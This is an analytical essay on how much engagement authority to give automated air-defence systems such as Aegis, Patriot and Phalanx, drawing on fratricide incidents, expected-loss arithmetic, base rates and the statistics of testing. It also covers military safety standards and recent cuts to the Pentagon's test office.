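A system's settings limit how much harm an operator can do by trusting it too much. Misplaced trust does little harm if the system may fire only at objects that no friendly aircraft resembles. But if it may fire at any fast object nearby, even a careful supervisor with two seconds to react will not prevent every mistake. Officers and engineers choose these settings before the watch begins, sometimes years before.

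### Four functions, automated separately

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. It divides the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so calling a weapon "automatic" does not specify which functions are automated or how far.

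| Function | Aegis | Patriot | Phalanx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering (detect and track) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Analysing (identify) | Preset rules, or sailors by hand | Automatic or manual, depending on a setting | Fixed tests of course and speed |
| Deciding (whether to fire) | A sailor, or preset rules in Auto-Special | An operator in semi-automatic mode, the computer in automatic mode | The gun, in automatic mode |
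| Acting (launch, aim, guide) | Automatic, if the launchers are enabled | Automatic, if a launcher is ready | Automatic |

All three systems gather information automatically. The U.S. Navy's fact file *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) puts the Aegis radar's tracking capacity at more than 100 targets, far more than a crew could plot by hand during a raid.

On the ten-step scale that Parasuraman and colleagues used for decisions, a computer that acts only with a person's approval is just one step below a computer that gives the person a limited time to object. The difference is large for a crew, because a system that allows only a veto will fire even if the operator is distracted, confused or away from the console, when a system that needs approval would hold its fire.

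*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) supports dividing the work at this point. In its experiment, a computer found and identified the target while the person flying kept control of weapon release. People responded faster to a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation, and they made fewer tracking errors than under manual control. The paper concludes that pilots should keep the final decision to release a weapon. But the experiment does not show how many missiles would get through while a crew gave its approval.

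*Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a training text for fire-control sailors, describes a Ship Self-Defense System that either recommends an engagement or, in automatic mode, carries it out. It can fire weapons, jam the attacker electronically, release chaff or a decoy, or combine these. Automating decoys is easier to justify than automating gunfire, because a decoy released by mistake seldom kills anyone. Chaff can still be dangerous, as in 1991, when the Missouri's chaff drew the Jarrett's fire.

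### The choices in order

The class of target comes first because it limits how bad a mistake can be. National policy may already rule some classes out, and Scharre (2023) breaks down the American directive on the subject. A weapon can sense a class only through a signature, such as sound, speed or radio emissions. According to CNAS (2021), the American "Fido" torpedo of 1943 homed in on the sound of German submarines. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, gives the example of radio frequencies that civilian objects do not generally emit. Whoever writes the rule has to check what else shares the signature. For example, a Tornado jet flying home met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile.

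The next choice is the area in which the system may fire without approval. The American paper compares a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex with artillery fire on the same ground. Air defence is harder to confine because friendly aircraft, airliners and attackers can all cross the same airspace. Excluding an airline corridor protects the airliners in it but gives an attacker a safe route in.

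The area also has to include everywhere the interceptor might go. According to Hawley's report for CNAS, the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown began when radar interference made Patriot show a track where there was no object. The interceptor flew there, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. If he is right, checking the jet's identity would not have prevented the launch, because nobody was aiming at the jet.

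Permission to fire also needs a time limit, since it rests on facts that can change. The American paper notes that even an attack on an authorised target becomes unintended if the two sides agree a ceasefire between authorisation and firing. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) lists 565 questions for military planners, grouped under 13 kinds of risk. One is that a mission lasts so long, or covers so much ground, that the earlier assessment no longer applies. A much smaller change can have the same effect on a ship, where permission that was safe with every friendly aircraft on deck becomes dangerous as soon as one takes off.

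The fourth choice is how much evidence of identity to require. This depends on the base rate, the share of all tracks that are hostile. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a U.S. Navy commander, quotes Defense Science Board figures for the first 30 days of the 2003 war in Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, which the board described as a ratio of 4,000 friendly to 1 enemy.

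Suppose the odds of a track being hostile are 1 to 4,000, one friendly aircraft in 20 fails to answer IFF, and no enemy answers. A missing reply makes the odds 20 times higher, or 1 to 200, so the track is still almost certainly friendly. If a fault silences half the friendly aircraft, a missing reply only doubles the odds, to 1 to 2,000. A rule for automatic fire should therefore require positive evidence that a track is hostile, such as a flight path that only a missile could follow.

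In 1988, the crew of the frigate USS Sides correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as civilian by comparing its track with a list of criteria. The Sides was 18 nautical miles from the Vincennes and had a less advanced radar. Montgomery reports that its captain said in 2000 that the aircraft "did not meet any of the threat parameters". The captain knew the outcome by then, and his ship had not been in the gun battle. Still, both ships were watching the same aircraft, so the airliner's behaviour alone cannot explain the Vincennes's mistake.

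Choosing between approval before the shot and a veto makes sense only after that, because either adds little unless the operator has independent evidence and time to use it. The American paper concedes that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve the system's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment".

Finally, someone must have the authority to change the settings. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to engage, even in self-defence, and required its own controllers to authorise every shot. Hawley argues that this in effect took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for controllers to authorise each shot. Placing authority too high in the chain of command can therefore amount to a ban on firing, but leaving it too low is also dangerous. In the second shootdown, an officer released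 a shot by changing one setting without taking account of another. Anyone who can change one setting therefore needs to see all the others that affect whether the weapon will fire.

### Aegis doctrine statements

Before deployment, an Aegis crew learns what threats to expect in the region and writes doctrine statements for them. Each statement is an if-then rule. According to Montgomery, it can refer to a track's position, course and speed, whether the track is approaching and how close it will pass, its identity and IFF reply, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. The crew is supposed to update the rules when the ship moves to a region with different threats. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a U.S. military specification for technical manuals, requires writers to describe what a ship's combat system can and cannot do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation, partly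 to help crews develop such doctrine.

This design lets people who know the local conditions decide what counts as a threat. It also makes the crew responsible for how the rules combine. Suppose one rule labels as hostile any fast, approaching aircraft that does not answer IFF, and another tells the system to fire at any hostile track within 20 kilometres. Together, the rules make the system fire at a friendly jet with a dead transponder, a problem that an officer who checks each rule separately will miss.

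Operators seem aware of this difficulty. Montgomery, who interviewed some of them, reports that they lacked confidence in Aegis's automatic operation partly because they did not understand how the statements interact. They also knew that unsettled air and coastal clutter can make a radar show contacts that do not exist or miss ones that do. The radar's error rate is classified, so outsiders can't judge how much of this distrust is warranted.

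The Navy has put a deliberate human step before engagement. Besides the rules, each ship has a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch that can disable the missile launchers. Montgomery writes that the Navy does not operate Aegis without the human step, and that officers regard the decision to kill as the captain's. SIPRI describes crews using the automatic mode against anti-ship missiles, which suggests that Montgomery's description fits routine operations better than an attack in progress.

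She thinks the routine itself is dangerous. Her paper opens with an imagined Chinese attack on the destroyer USS Nitze in the South China Sea. The captain has required approval for each engagement because an accidental shot could start a conflict, and when the alarm sounds the missiles are less than five seconds away. Real captains face the same trade-off, because requiring approval may be the right choice for hundreds of uneventful days and then get the crew killed when an attack comes.

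### Patriot's two modes

Patriot crews have a much coarser choice, between semi-automatic and automatic modes. Hawley describes automatic mode as "mostly an all-or-none" setting, with few points at which operators can influence the computer's logic during an engagement.

Hawley traces the mode to Safeguard, a system that the United States built in the early 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A systems engineer at Patriot's main contractor told him that the company had adapted Safeguard's logic. Once someone had authorised Safeguard to begin, its computer controlled most of the battle. This was reasonable for a nuclear war, when the risk of doing nothing would have been enormous. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft, where it is much easier to misidentify a track. Hawley calls its rules "brittle" there because they work poorly in unusual or ambiguous situations.

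The Army initially told units not to use automatic mode. It adopted the mode after the 1991 war, when Patriot's apparent success against Scuds had raised confidence in it. Hawley still thinks automatic mode is right for a saturation attack, in which so many ballistic missiles arrive at once that operators cannot handle them.

Restricting automatic fire to one class of target works only if the system identifies that class correctly. When Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the batteries were in an automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The restriction did not protect the jet because the system had reported a ballistic missile.

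### Phalanx's fixed tests

Phalanx gives its crew the least say in what it fires at. The designers fixed its three tests of approach, course and speed. The crew can adjust the speed limits and switch the automatic mode on or off, but does not write new rules for each region. A sailor can learn quite easily what the gun will do, though the gun cannot respond to anything the tests leave out.

The test of whether an object could hit the ship depends on small angles. At about 5 nautical miles, where the gun's fire-control radar locks on, an aircraft heading 2 degrees to one side of the ship will pass about 320 metres away. A friendly aircraft flying almost directly towards the ship can therefore look like an attacker until the last few seconds, even if its pilot intends to turn away.

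The speed limits raise a different problem now that ships also face slow drones. A propeller-driven attack drone might fly at 50 metres per second and a friendly helicopter at 70. A minimum speed of 100 metres per second protects the helicopter but also prevents the gun from firing at the drone. A minimum of 40 lets the gun fire at both. No minimum speed can allow fire at the drone while protecting the helicopter, because the drone is slower. The crew would need further evidence, such as a camera image, and they usually have more time to examine a drone than a missile.

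### Weapons control status and hold fire

In American usage, the weapons control status has three settings.

| Status | What a unit may fire at | A track that nobody can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence, or on a specific order | Do not fire, unless it attacks |
| Weapons tight | Tracks identified as hostile | Do not fire, unless it attacks |
| Weapons free | Anything not identified as friendly | May fire |

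The step from weapons tight to weapons free matters most for automatic systems because it lets them fire at tracks that have not been identified. Under weapons tight, a person or the system must first identify the track as hostile. Weapons free permits fire at any track not identified as friendly, which may include a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed. Commanders can set a different status for different kinds of target, such as weapons free for ballistic missiles and weapons tight for aircraft.

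The status is separate from the engagement mode. A battery under weapons tight may still be in automatic mode, in which case the computer's "hostile" label is enough for a shot. The self-defence exception can weaken even the strictest status, because a false label can trigger it. Hawley notes that the crew that fired at the Tornado was allowed to fire in self-defence because Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile that attacks radars.

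Hold fire is an emergency order to stop shooting. In American usage, it also requires the crew to stop missiles already in flight from reaching the target, if the system allows it. A cease-fire order stops new shots but lets missiles in flight continue. Patriot operators can abort a missile after launch, but a gun crew cannot stop rounds it has already fired. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because he had not ended the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crew believed they were firing at a ballistic missile and may not have known that they had hit an aircraft.

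On some consoles "hold fire" is also a setting, as it was for the Vincennes's Phalanx guns. As with Patriot's launchers on standby, whoever releases the hold may be authorising a shot without realising it.

### Comparing expected losses

Whether to require approval depends partly on how much the delay would cost. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a way of choosing between a person and a machine for detecting failures. They compared how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, then weighted these mistakes by their costs and by the chance that a failure was present. The same reasoning can compare automatic fire with approval for one kind of track. It needs six numbers:

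- *p* is the chance that the track is hostile.
- *k* is the chance that a shot stops it.
- *L* is the loss if it gets through.
- *F* is the loss if the system hits a friend or civilian.
- *d* is the share of successful intercepts that review would lose by delay.
- *r* is the share of mistaken shots that review would catch.

Under automatic fire, a hostile track gets through with probability 1 − k. For simplicity, assume that every shot at a friendly aircraft hits. The expected loss is then

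p·(1 − k)·L + (1 − p)·F.

If a person reviews each shot first, the chance of stopping a hostile track falls from k to k·(1 − d), but only a share 1 − r of the mistaken shots still happen. The expected loss becomes

p·[1 − k·(1 − d)]·L + (1 − p)·(1 − r)·F.

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that automatic firing does better when

p·k·L·d > (1 − p)·F·r.

The left side is the loss that speed prevents, and the right side is the loss that review prevents. The table shows two illustrative cases, with losses counted in lives. A destroyer has a crew of roughly 300, a two-seat jet carries two people, and 290 people died on Iran Air Flight 655.

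| | Sea-skimming missile | Unidentified airliner |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance that it is hostile | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| k, chance that a shot stops it | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| L, loss if it gets through | 300 | 300 |
| d, intercepts lost by delay | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| F, loss from a mistaken shot | 2 | 290 |
| r, mistakes that review catches | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prevented by speed, p·k·L·d | 108 | 0.12 |
| Prevented by review, (1 − p)·F·r | 0.1 | about 144 |
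| Expected loss, automatic fire | about 54 | about 288 |
| Expected loss, approval | about 162 | about 144 |
| Expected loss, no shot at all | 270 | 3 |

Automatic fire is better against the missile and approval is better for the airliner, in both cases by a factor of more than 1,000. But for the airliner, even approval is much worse than not firing. It has an expected loss of 144 lives, because the reviewer catches only half of the mistakes, compared with three for not firing. The inequality compares only two ways of shooting, so a planner has to decide which classes of target the system may fire at before choosing between approval and veto.

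A planner can estimate r from an exercise as one minus the over-reliance rate for "hostile" labels. This gives 0.3 for the trusting operator in the earlier example and 0.8 for the sceptical one. The sceptical operator also rejected 8 per cent of correct labels, and the planner should add those lost intercepts to the losses from delay.

Delay does more harm when several attackers arrive together. In the earlier case, six missiles cross the horizon 90 seconds away, and one officer needs 15 seconds for each approval. If interceptors must launch within 60 seconds to be useful, the officer approves four in time and is too late for the other two, so d is one third. Against a single missile, d is close to zero. A captain could therefore require approval for a single missile detected early and switch to automatic fire for a raid.

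### Can a crew rely on the numbers?

In combat, all six numbers are guesses. Even k is hard to establish in peacetime. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported in 2018 that no one could properly assess how likely the Navy's newest destroyers were to defeat a whole raid until the Navy provided an accredited computer model of Aegis.

Some of the guesses matter much less than others. With k at 0.1 instead of 0.8, speed would still prevent a loss of 13.5 in the missile example, far more than the 0.1 that review prevents. The 300 for L is probably too high, since two Exocets hit the Stark and 37 of its crew died. With L at 37 and k back at 0.8, speed still prevents a loss of about 13. Planners can try a range of values before a deployment, and if every plausible value gives the same answer, they don't need an exact value.

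An error in p can reverse the answer. The crew of the cruiser Gettysburg fired at returning jets that they believed were enemy missiles. With p at 0.9, the arithmetic strongly favours automatic fire. But if a missing IFF reply is the only evidence, and the odds are 1 to 200 as in the earlier example, p is about 0.005. Speed then prevents a loss of 0.6 and review prevents a loss of 1.0, so approval does better. The formula cannot correct a crew's error about p, and such errors are most likely when people expect an attack.

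Planners also need a separate estimate of p for each class of target, because a weapon's overall record can be misleading for a particular class. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 war, including the two that hit friendly aircraft. The other nine match the nine ballistic missiles in Montgomery's figures. Across all 11, p would be 9 ÷ 11, or about 0.82, which looks high enough to support automatic fire. But if these totals are complete, the Tornado was the only target that crews engaged as an anti-radiation missile, and it was friendly. One case is too few to estimate p for that class, but it is enough to show that the overall figure should not be used for it.

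### Adding up lives on two sides

The formula also gives a passenger's life and a sailor's life equal weight. The sailors accepted some risk by joining a navy, and the ship's weapons exist partly to protect them, while the passengers accepted no such risk and gain nothing from the ship's survival. Montgomery describes a conflict between a crew's right to defend itself and its duty to distinguish civilians from enemies. A planner who counts all deaths equally takes a position on that conflict, perhaps without noticing.

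Defenders of the method can reply that a planner may give civilian lives extra weight, which at least makes the judgement visible. In the missile example, the loss on the right would have to count more than 1,000 times as much before review did better, so the moral disagreement makes no practical difference. It does matter if the object might instead be an airliner with 290 people aboard. At p = 0.6, speed prevents a loss of 72 and review prevents a loss of 58, so automatic fire does better. Counting each passenger as two sailors raises the figure for review to 116, and review then does better.

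Giving civilian harm extra weight in the calculation does not answer the objection that no benefit to the crew can justify certain risks to civilians. It is better to set a limit by forbidding automatic fire wherever an airliner might plausibly match the criteria, and to weigh the risks to crew and civilians only in the other cases. This limit may put the crew in greater danger, and someone with authority should decide openly beforehand whether to accept that.

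A figure of 2 for a two-seat jet also leaves out harms other than deaths. A mistaken shot in peacetime can start a conflict, which is why the captain in Montgomery's story required approval. It can also make a force's own pilots afraid of its defences. In a third Patriot incident in 2003, an American F-16 pilot fired at a battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft, and destroyed the radar. Another pilot said afterwards that there was now one fewer Patriot radar that could target them.

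### Claims of speed

Planners can misuse d more easily than the other numbers, because almost any delay sounds dangerous in a war. The United States said at the UN talks that autonomous functions would probably be more appropriate than manual control in a growing number of situations. Bode and Watts object to this kind of expansion. They argue that militaries have handed tasks to air-defence systems one at a time, and that each step has made a smaller human role seem normal. On this view, the need to stop missiles within seconds gradually becomes an accepted reason for automating other decisions.

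The best reply is to demand a timeline for each kind of target. For a sentry gun that detects a person walking 3 kilometres away, d is practically zero. A drone flying at 50 metres per second and first detected at 28 kilometres takes more than nine minutes to arrive. An officer who needs 15 seconds for each approval could consider up to 37 such drones in that time, though fewer in practice because interceptors also need time to fly. The case for automatic fire at slow drones therefore depends mainly on there being many of them or on detecting them late, and planners should have to show that one of these applies. Stumborg and colleagues would similarly have planners show that the military advantage of autonomy is proportionate to the extra risk.

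Bode and Watts's argument also exposes a weakness in the formula. They say that operators need to understand how the system works and the situation around it, and be able to question its decisions. An overloaded or badly informed operator can do none of this, so r falls towards zero, the right side of the inequality shrinks, and automatic fire appears to do better. A military could therefore let human review deteriorate and then cite its failures as a reason to abolish it.

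Planners can partly avoid this by using the value of r that a rested, well-informed crew could achieve, not the value the present crew achieves. If the gap is large, improving review may save more lives than removing it. They can also compare each proposed step with full approval, not just with the previous step, so that they judge the combined effect of several small delegations. Neither measure helps if the target leaves no time for useful review. Then r is close to zero even for a rested, well-informed crew, and the only remaining way to protect friendly aircraft is to keep the automatic mode off whenever those aircraft could match the system's criteria.

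## Testing the system before crews rely on it

Before a crew has good reason to trust an automated engagement system, testers must show that it hits real threats and that it spares friends and civilians in the traffic it will meet. The first is easier to show, because a test range can supply a target and testers can see whether the interceptor destroys it. For the second, they need to expose the system to thousands of harmless aircraft.

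The Defense Science Board (2005), in the public summary of its review of the 2003 Iraq war, called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight intercepts as successes and the ninth as probable. But Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) reports that the Army's earlier testing had consisted of a few intercept tests against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. During the war, coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many of them with features that no test had included.

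### Why most hostile labels can be wrong

The board's report confirms that there were about 4,000 friendly flights for each hostile missile. (The exact figure is nearer 4,600 to 1.) Suppose a system correctly labels 99 per cent of missiles as hostile and wrongly labels one friendly track in 1,000 as hostile. For every missile and the 4,000 friendly tracks around it, the system produces

correct hostile labels = 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

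false hostile labels = 4,000 × 0.001 = 4

share of hostile labels that are right = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 4) = about 20%.

So a system that sounds very accurate is wrong about four out of five tracks it calls hostile. Better detection hardly helps, since even if the system caught every missile, only 20 per cent of its hostile labels would be right. For 99 per cent of them to be right, the system could mislabel no more than one friendly track in 400,000.

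The example assumes that each flight produces one track, which one battery labels once. The theatre had about 60 Patriot batteries in 2003, and the board estimated that they had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If every battery had labelled every flight once, an error rate of one in 1,000 would have produced about 2,500 false hostile labels. In fact, only two false labels led to shots at friendly aircraft. Patriot's real error rate must have been much lower than in the example, or crews rejected most of the false labels.

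The example also assumes that the ratio of friendly aircraft to missiles is the same everywhere and at all times. If ten missiles arrive while 40 friendly aircraft are nearby, the ratio is only 4 to 1, and more than 99 per cent of hostile labels are right. On a night with no missiles, every hostile label is wrong. A crew should therefore give the same label very different weight at different times, and it cannot work out how much from a single accuracy figure measured on a test range.

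Other evidence can make a hostile label far more reliable. The next table applies two checks to the same system. The first treats a track as hostile only if it also fails to answer IFF, and assumes that missiles never answer. The second routes friendly aircraft through safe corridors where the system may not fire, which in this example removes 90 per cent of them from the airspace where it may.

| Check | False labels per missile | Hostile labels that are right |
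|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 20% |
| IFF, with half of friendly aircraft silent | 2 | 33% |
| Corridors | 0.4 | 71% |
| IFF, with 5% of friendly aircraft silent | 0.2 | 83% |
| Corridors and IFF, with 5% silent | 0.02 | 98% |

The board found that Mode IV, the military IFF mode in use, had "performed very poorly". It recommended both measures, repairs to Mode IV and safe return corridors. The table also holds only if IFF faults are unrelated to labelling errors. If a battery has not loaded its IFF codes, it gets no IFF reply from any friendly aircraft, and the check removes no false labels.

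A second radar could provide another check, but batteries often lacked one. The board found that Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft could not reliably exchange tracks or tell which tracks referred to the same object. It wrote that a Patriot battery "can be very much alone". Testing a battery by itself on a range will not show whether the network it depends on works.

### How many clean trials are enough

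Testers can never prove that an error rate is zero, but they can show that it is probably below some limit. Suppose a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. For small error rates this gives

*p* = about 3 ÷ *n*,

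because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To show that a system mislabels fewer than one friendly track in 10,000, testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without a mistake. A single mistake raises the requirement to about 47,000.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
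| 1 in 400,000 | 1.2 million | 1.9 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Suppose Patriot's "hundreds" of simulated flight paths were 500, and that it labelled all of them correctly. The upper bound on its error rate would be 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6 per cent. At that rate, it could mislabel almost 250 aircraft over the war's 41,000 sorties. Even 30,000 trials without an error would leave a good deal of doubt, because the upper bound would still be one error in 10,000. At that rate, with 4,000 friendly tracks for every incoming missile, 29 per cent of the tracks labelled hostile would be friendly.

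Showing that a system can hit its targets takes far fewer trials, because nobody expects an interceptor to miss only once in 10,000 shots. If all nine intercepts in 2003 succeeded, we can be 95 per cent confident that Patriot would hit at least 72 per cent of similar missiles. That estimate may not hold for other missiles, since the board noted that the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight.

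The independence of the trials matters as much as their number. If testers feed the same flight path into the same software 30,000 times, they will probably get the same answer each time and learn only how the system handles that one flight. Testing it on thousands of airliners flying one route is not much better. The trials also have to resemble the traffic the system will meet, and nobody knows exactly what that will be in a future war.

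### Simulation, recorded traffic and live exercises

A simulator is the only practical way to run millions of trials. It can also mix friendly jets with incoming missiles in ways too dangerous to try with real pilots. But it contains only what its builders thought to include. It would have reproduced the radar interference that Hawley blames for the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown only if someone had modelled it. Three million simulated flights without an error are therefore strong evidence that errors are rare in the simulator, but much weaker evidence that they are rare in real use.

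Engineers can replay recorded traffic, which contains real aircraft, radar clutter and transponder faults, through each new version of the software. A ship that records 100 friendly tracks a day collects 30,000 in 300 days. Ten such ships collect that many in a month, though ships that sail together will record many of the same aircraft. Engineers need an independent record of what each aircraft was. They also need the raw radar signals, because they cannot tell from finished tracks alone whether the computer formed them correctly. Peacetime recordings contain few damaged aircraft, little jamming and almost no attackers.

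In a live exercise, testers can try the radar, IFF, radio links and crew together. But a two-week exercise with 200 sorties a day provides only 2,800 trials, so reaching 30,000 would take about 11 such exercises. Safety rules also keep aircraft from flying as they would in combat, and realistic targets can be scarce. A separate Defense Science Board task force on aerial targets (2005) warned that the military would run out of the old F-4 fighters it was converting into drones, which were then its only full-sized aircraft targets.

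Exercises had exposed the problem with Mode IV before the 2003 war. The board wrote that it "remains puzzled" about why no one had put enough resolve and money into repairing the fault properly. More testing would not have prevented this failure, because the armed forces already knew about the fault and had not fixed it.

The three methods work best when testers use each to check another. If a simulator correctly predicts how the system will label the aircraft in an exercise, testers have better reason to trust its results for raids they cannot stage. They should still report the three sets of trials separately, because combining a million simulated flights with 2,800 real ones gives a result that depends almost entirely on the simulator.

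Tests also have to include the people who will use the system. Razin and Alexander, the second of whom worked at the Pentagon's test office, argue that testers must assess trust together with the users, and more than once. They also warn that manufacturers have an interest in raising trust as far as possible, while testers should want it to match what the system can do. They believe that the Patriot crews in both shootdowns had time to recognise that the tracks were not missiles, but had learned to trust the system when it reported something unusual. The British inquiry was less harsh, stressing how little time and information the crew that shot down the Tornado had. Testers could have gathered evidence on this before the war by planting false missile labels in an exercise.

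### How MIL-STD-882E grades software

American weapons programmes follow the Department of Defense's 2012 safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*. For most hazards, engineers combine the severity of a possible accident with its probability. An accident that could kill someone is "catastrophic", and one with a probability below about one in a million is generally "improbable". By the arithmetic above, testers would need about 3 million trials without an accident to demonstrate that probability directly.

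The standard does not require this for software, on the grounds that a software function's chance of failure is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be estimated from historical data. Engineers can estimate how fast a hydraulic pump will wear out by measuring wear in other pumps of the same kind. But software is usually written for one application, and a flaw in it produces the same error every time the same conditions occur.

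Engineers therefore grade software by how much control it has over the hazard. They identify the hazard, choose one of five control categories and combine it with the severity of the possible accident to get a criticality index. This index determines how thoroughly they must examine the software. The grades for an accident that could kill someone are as follows.

| Control category | What the software does | Index | Required work |
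|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Acts with no chance of a planned, safe intervention | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Acts, but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | The same |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that need someone or something else to complete them, with independent backups | 2 | The same, without the code |
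| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture, and do in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything related to safety | 5 | None |

Phalanx in automatic mode would probably fall into category 1, because its supervisor has almost no time to stop a shot. A slower system with a workable veto might reach category 2, but this would not reduce the required work. Human approval alone does not move a weapon into category 3, which also requires independent safeguards against each hazard. Past accidents show that an operator who approves shots based on the computer's own label is a poor independent safeguard.

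The standard also ranks remedies. Engineers should first try to eliminate the hazard through design, then reduce it through design changes, then add protective devices, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. For hazards that could kill, they should avoid relying on training alone. A programme that responds to false missile labels only by telling crews to be careful is using the lowest-ranked remedy.

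The criticality index measures how much effort goes into checking the software. A programme can complete every required task and still not know how often its software mislabels a friendly aircraft. If it skips the tasks for index 1, it must record the risk as high, and the programme manager then decides whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. The standard does not forbid fielding a poorly examined weapon, but it can make someone take responsibility for doing so.

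The Pentagon amended the standard in September 2023 to cover harm to civilians. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists the changes. They define civilian harm and add measures against it to the examples of requirements that programmes must identify. The plan behind the amendment named features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch. None of the changes Hales lists sets a maximum rate of mistaken shots.

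### Software updates and new theatres

A software change can invalidate earlier trials. If engineers narrow Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile, 30,000 trials of the old definition without an error do not show how often the new one is wrong. The engineers have to run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that the change has not broken something that used to work. These can take a long time. DOT&E records that the Army began a user test of a new Patriot software version in May 2012 and finished it in January 2013 with a second regression test.

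The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires tests after such changes to make sure the changes have not weakened critical safety features. It focuses particularly on new "operating states", meaning combinations of settings and conditions that the system can be in. If a change alters how the system moves from one state to another, the whole system may need another operational test.

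A change of procedure can be as dangerous as a change of software. Keeping the launchers on standby was a procedural change that reportedly contributed to the F/A-18 accident, and a programme that retests only after software updates would have missed the danger. *MIL-STD-882E* is broader and requires programmes to reconsider hazards when the system's users, missions or connected equipment change.

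An unchanged system also needs more evidence before it moves to a new theatre, such as when a battery that testers cleared for an empty desert is to go beside an international airport. The ratio of friendly to hostile tracks may differ, which changes the share of hostile labels that are correct even if the system makes errors at the same rate. The error rate may change as well, because the new theatre may have aircraft that resemble missiles, or a coastline that produces false tracks. Stumborg and colleagues ask planners to check that tests represented the depth, breadth and complexity of the intended environment as far as practicable.

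### What a trained classifier changes

Engineers write the rules of Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx, so they can read a rule and work out which friendly aircraft would match it. A classifier learns from examples how to sort objects into classes, and it stores what it learns as millions of numbers that mean little to a reader. The code analysis that *MIL-STD-882E* requires for the most critical software would still find faults in the program that runs the classifier, but would show little about how the classifier will label a particular aircraft. Testers therefore have to rely more heavily on trials.

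Those trials are also harder to generalise from, because a classifier may be confidently wrong about inputs unlike those it learned from. ARI says, for example, that a model trained on overhead images of Houston would not work well on images of Russia or Germany. Fixed rules can fail in new conditions too, as Patriot's did, so the difference is one of degree. But someone could have found the flaw in Patriot's missile criteria by comparing them with the flight path of a returning jet, whereas they might have to test a classifier on that jet to find a similar flaw.

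Retraining makes the sample-size problem worse because it may change any of a classifier's answers, including ones that used to be right. By contrast, an engineer who changes one rule can often identify the functions it affects and concentrate on retesting those. The Department of Defense directive requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram such systems with new data. Rapid updates help against an enemy who changes tactics every week, but releasing a new version every week leaves little time to run 30,000 new trials on each one.

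Recorded traffic can partly solve this, since a computer may be able to replay 30,000 tracks in hours. The classifier must not have learned from the recordings used in the test, or its score will be too high. Developers who keep adjusting the classifier until it passes will also gradually fit it to the test, so testers need to keep some recordings secret and replace them from time to time.

The 3 ÷ *n* bound applies only if the system meets the same mix of cases in service as in the trials, and enemies look for the cases it gets wrong. If attackers discover that a drone on a certain course looks like a light aircraft, they will send every drone on that course, and an error that was very rare in testing will become common. The directive calls for tests against "adaptive adversaries", which means having people try to fool the system as well as counting its mistakes on ordinary traffic.

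A classifier may still be the safer choice because it can use camera images and other evidence that simple tests of course and speed leave out. A lower rate of mistaken shots would justify much more testing. Developers should have to demonstrate that lower rate in the theatre where the weapon will be used.

### Faster fielding and a smaller test office

Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, because of concerns that the armed services were not testing weapons adequately (Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office, 2025). In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" there, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The department expected to save more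 than $300 million a year.

*Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) summarises a June 2026 report on the effects by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO counted a cut in authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. This is a larger fall than the earlier figures suggest because some of the authorised posts had been vacant. Staffing had partly recovered, to 45 positions, by September 2025. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after several years between 237 and 266.

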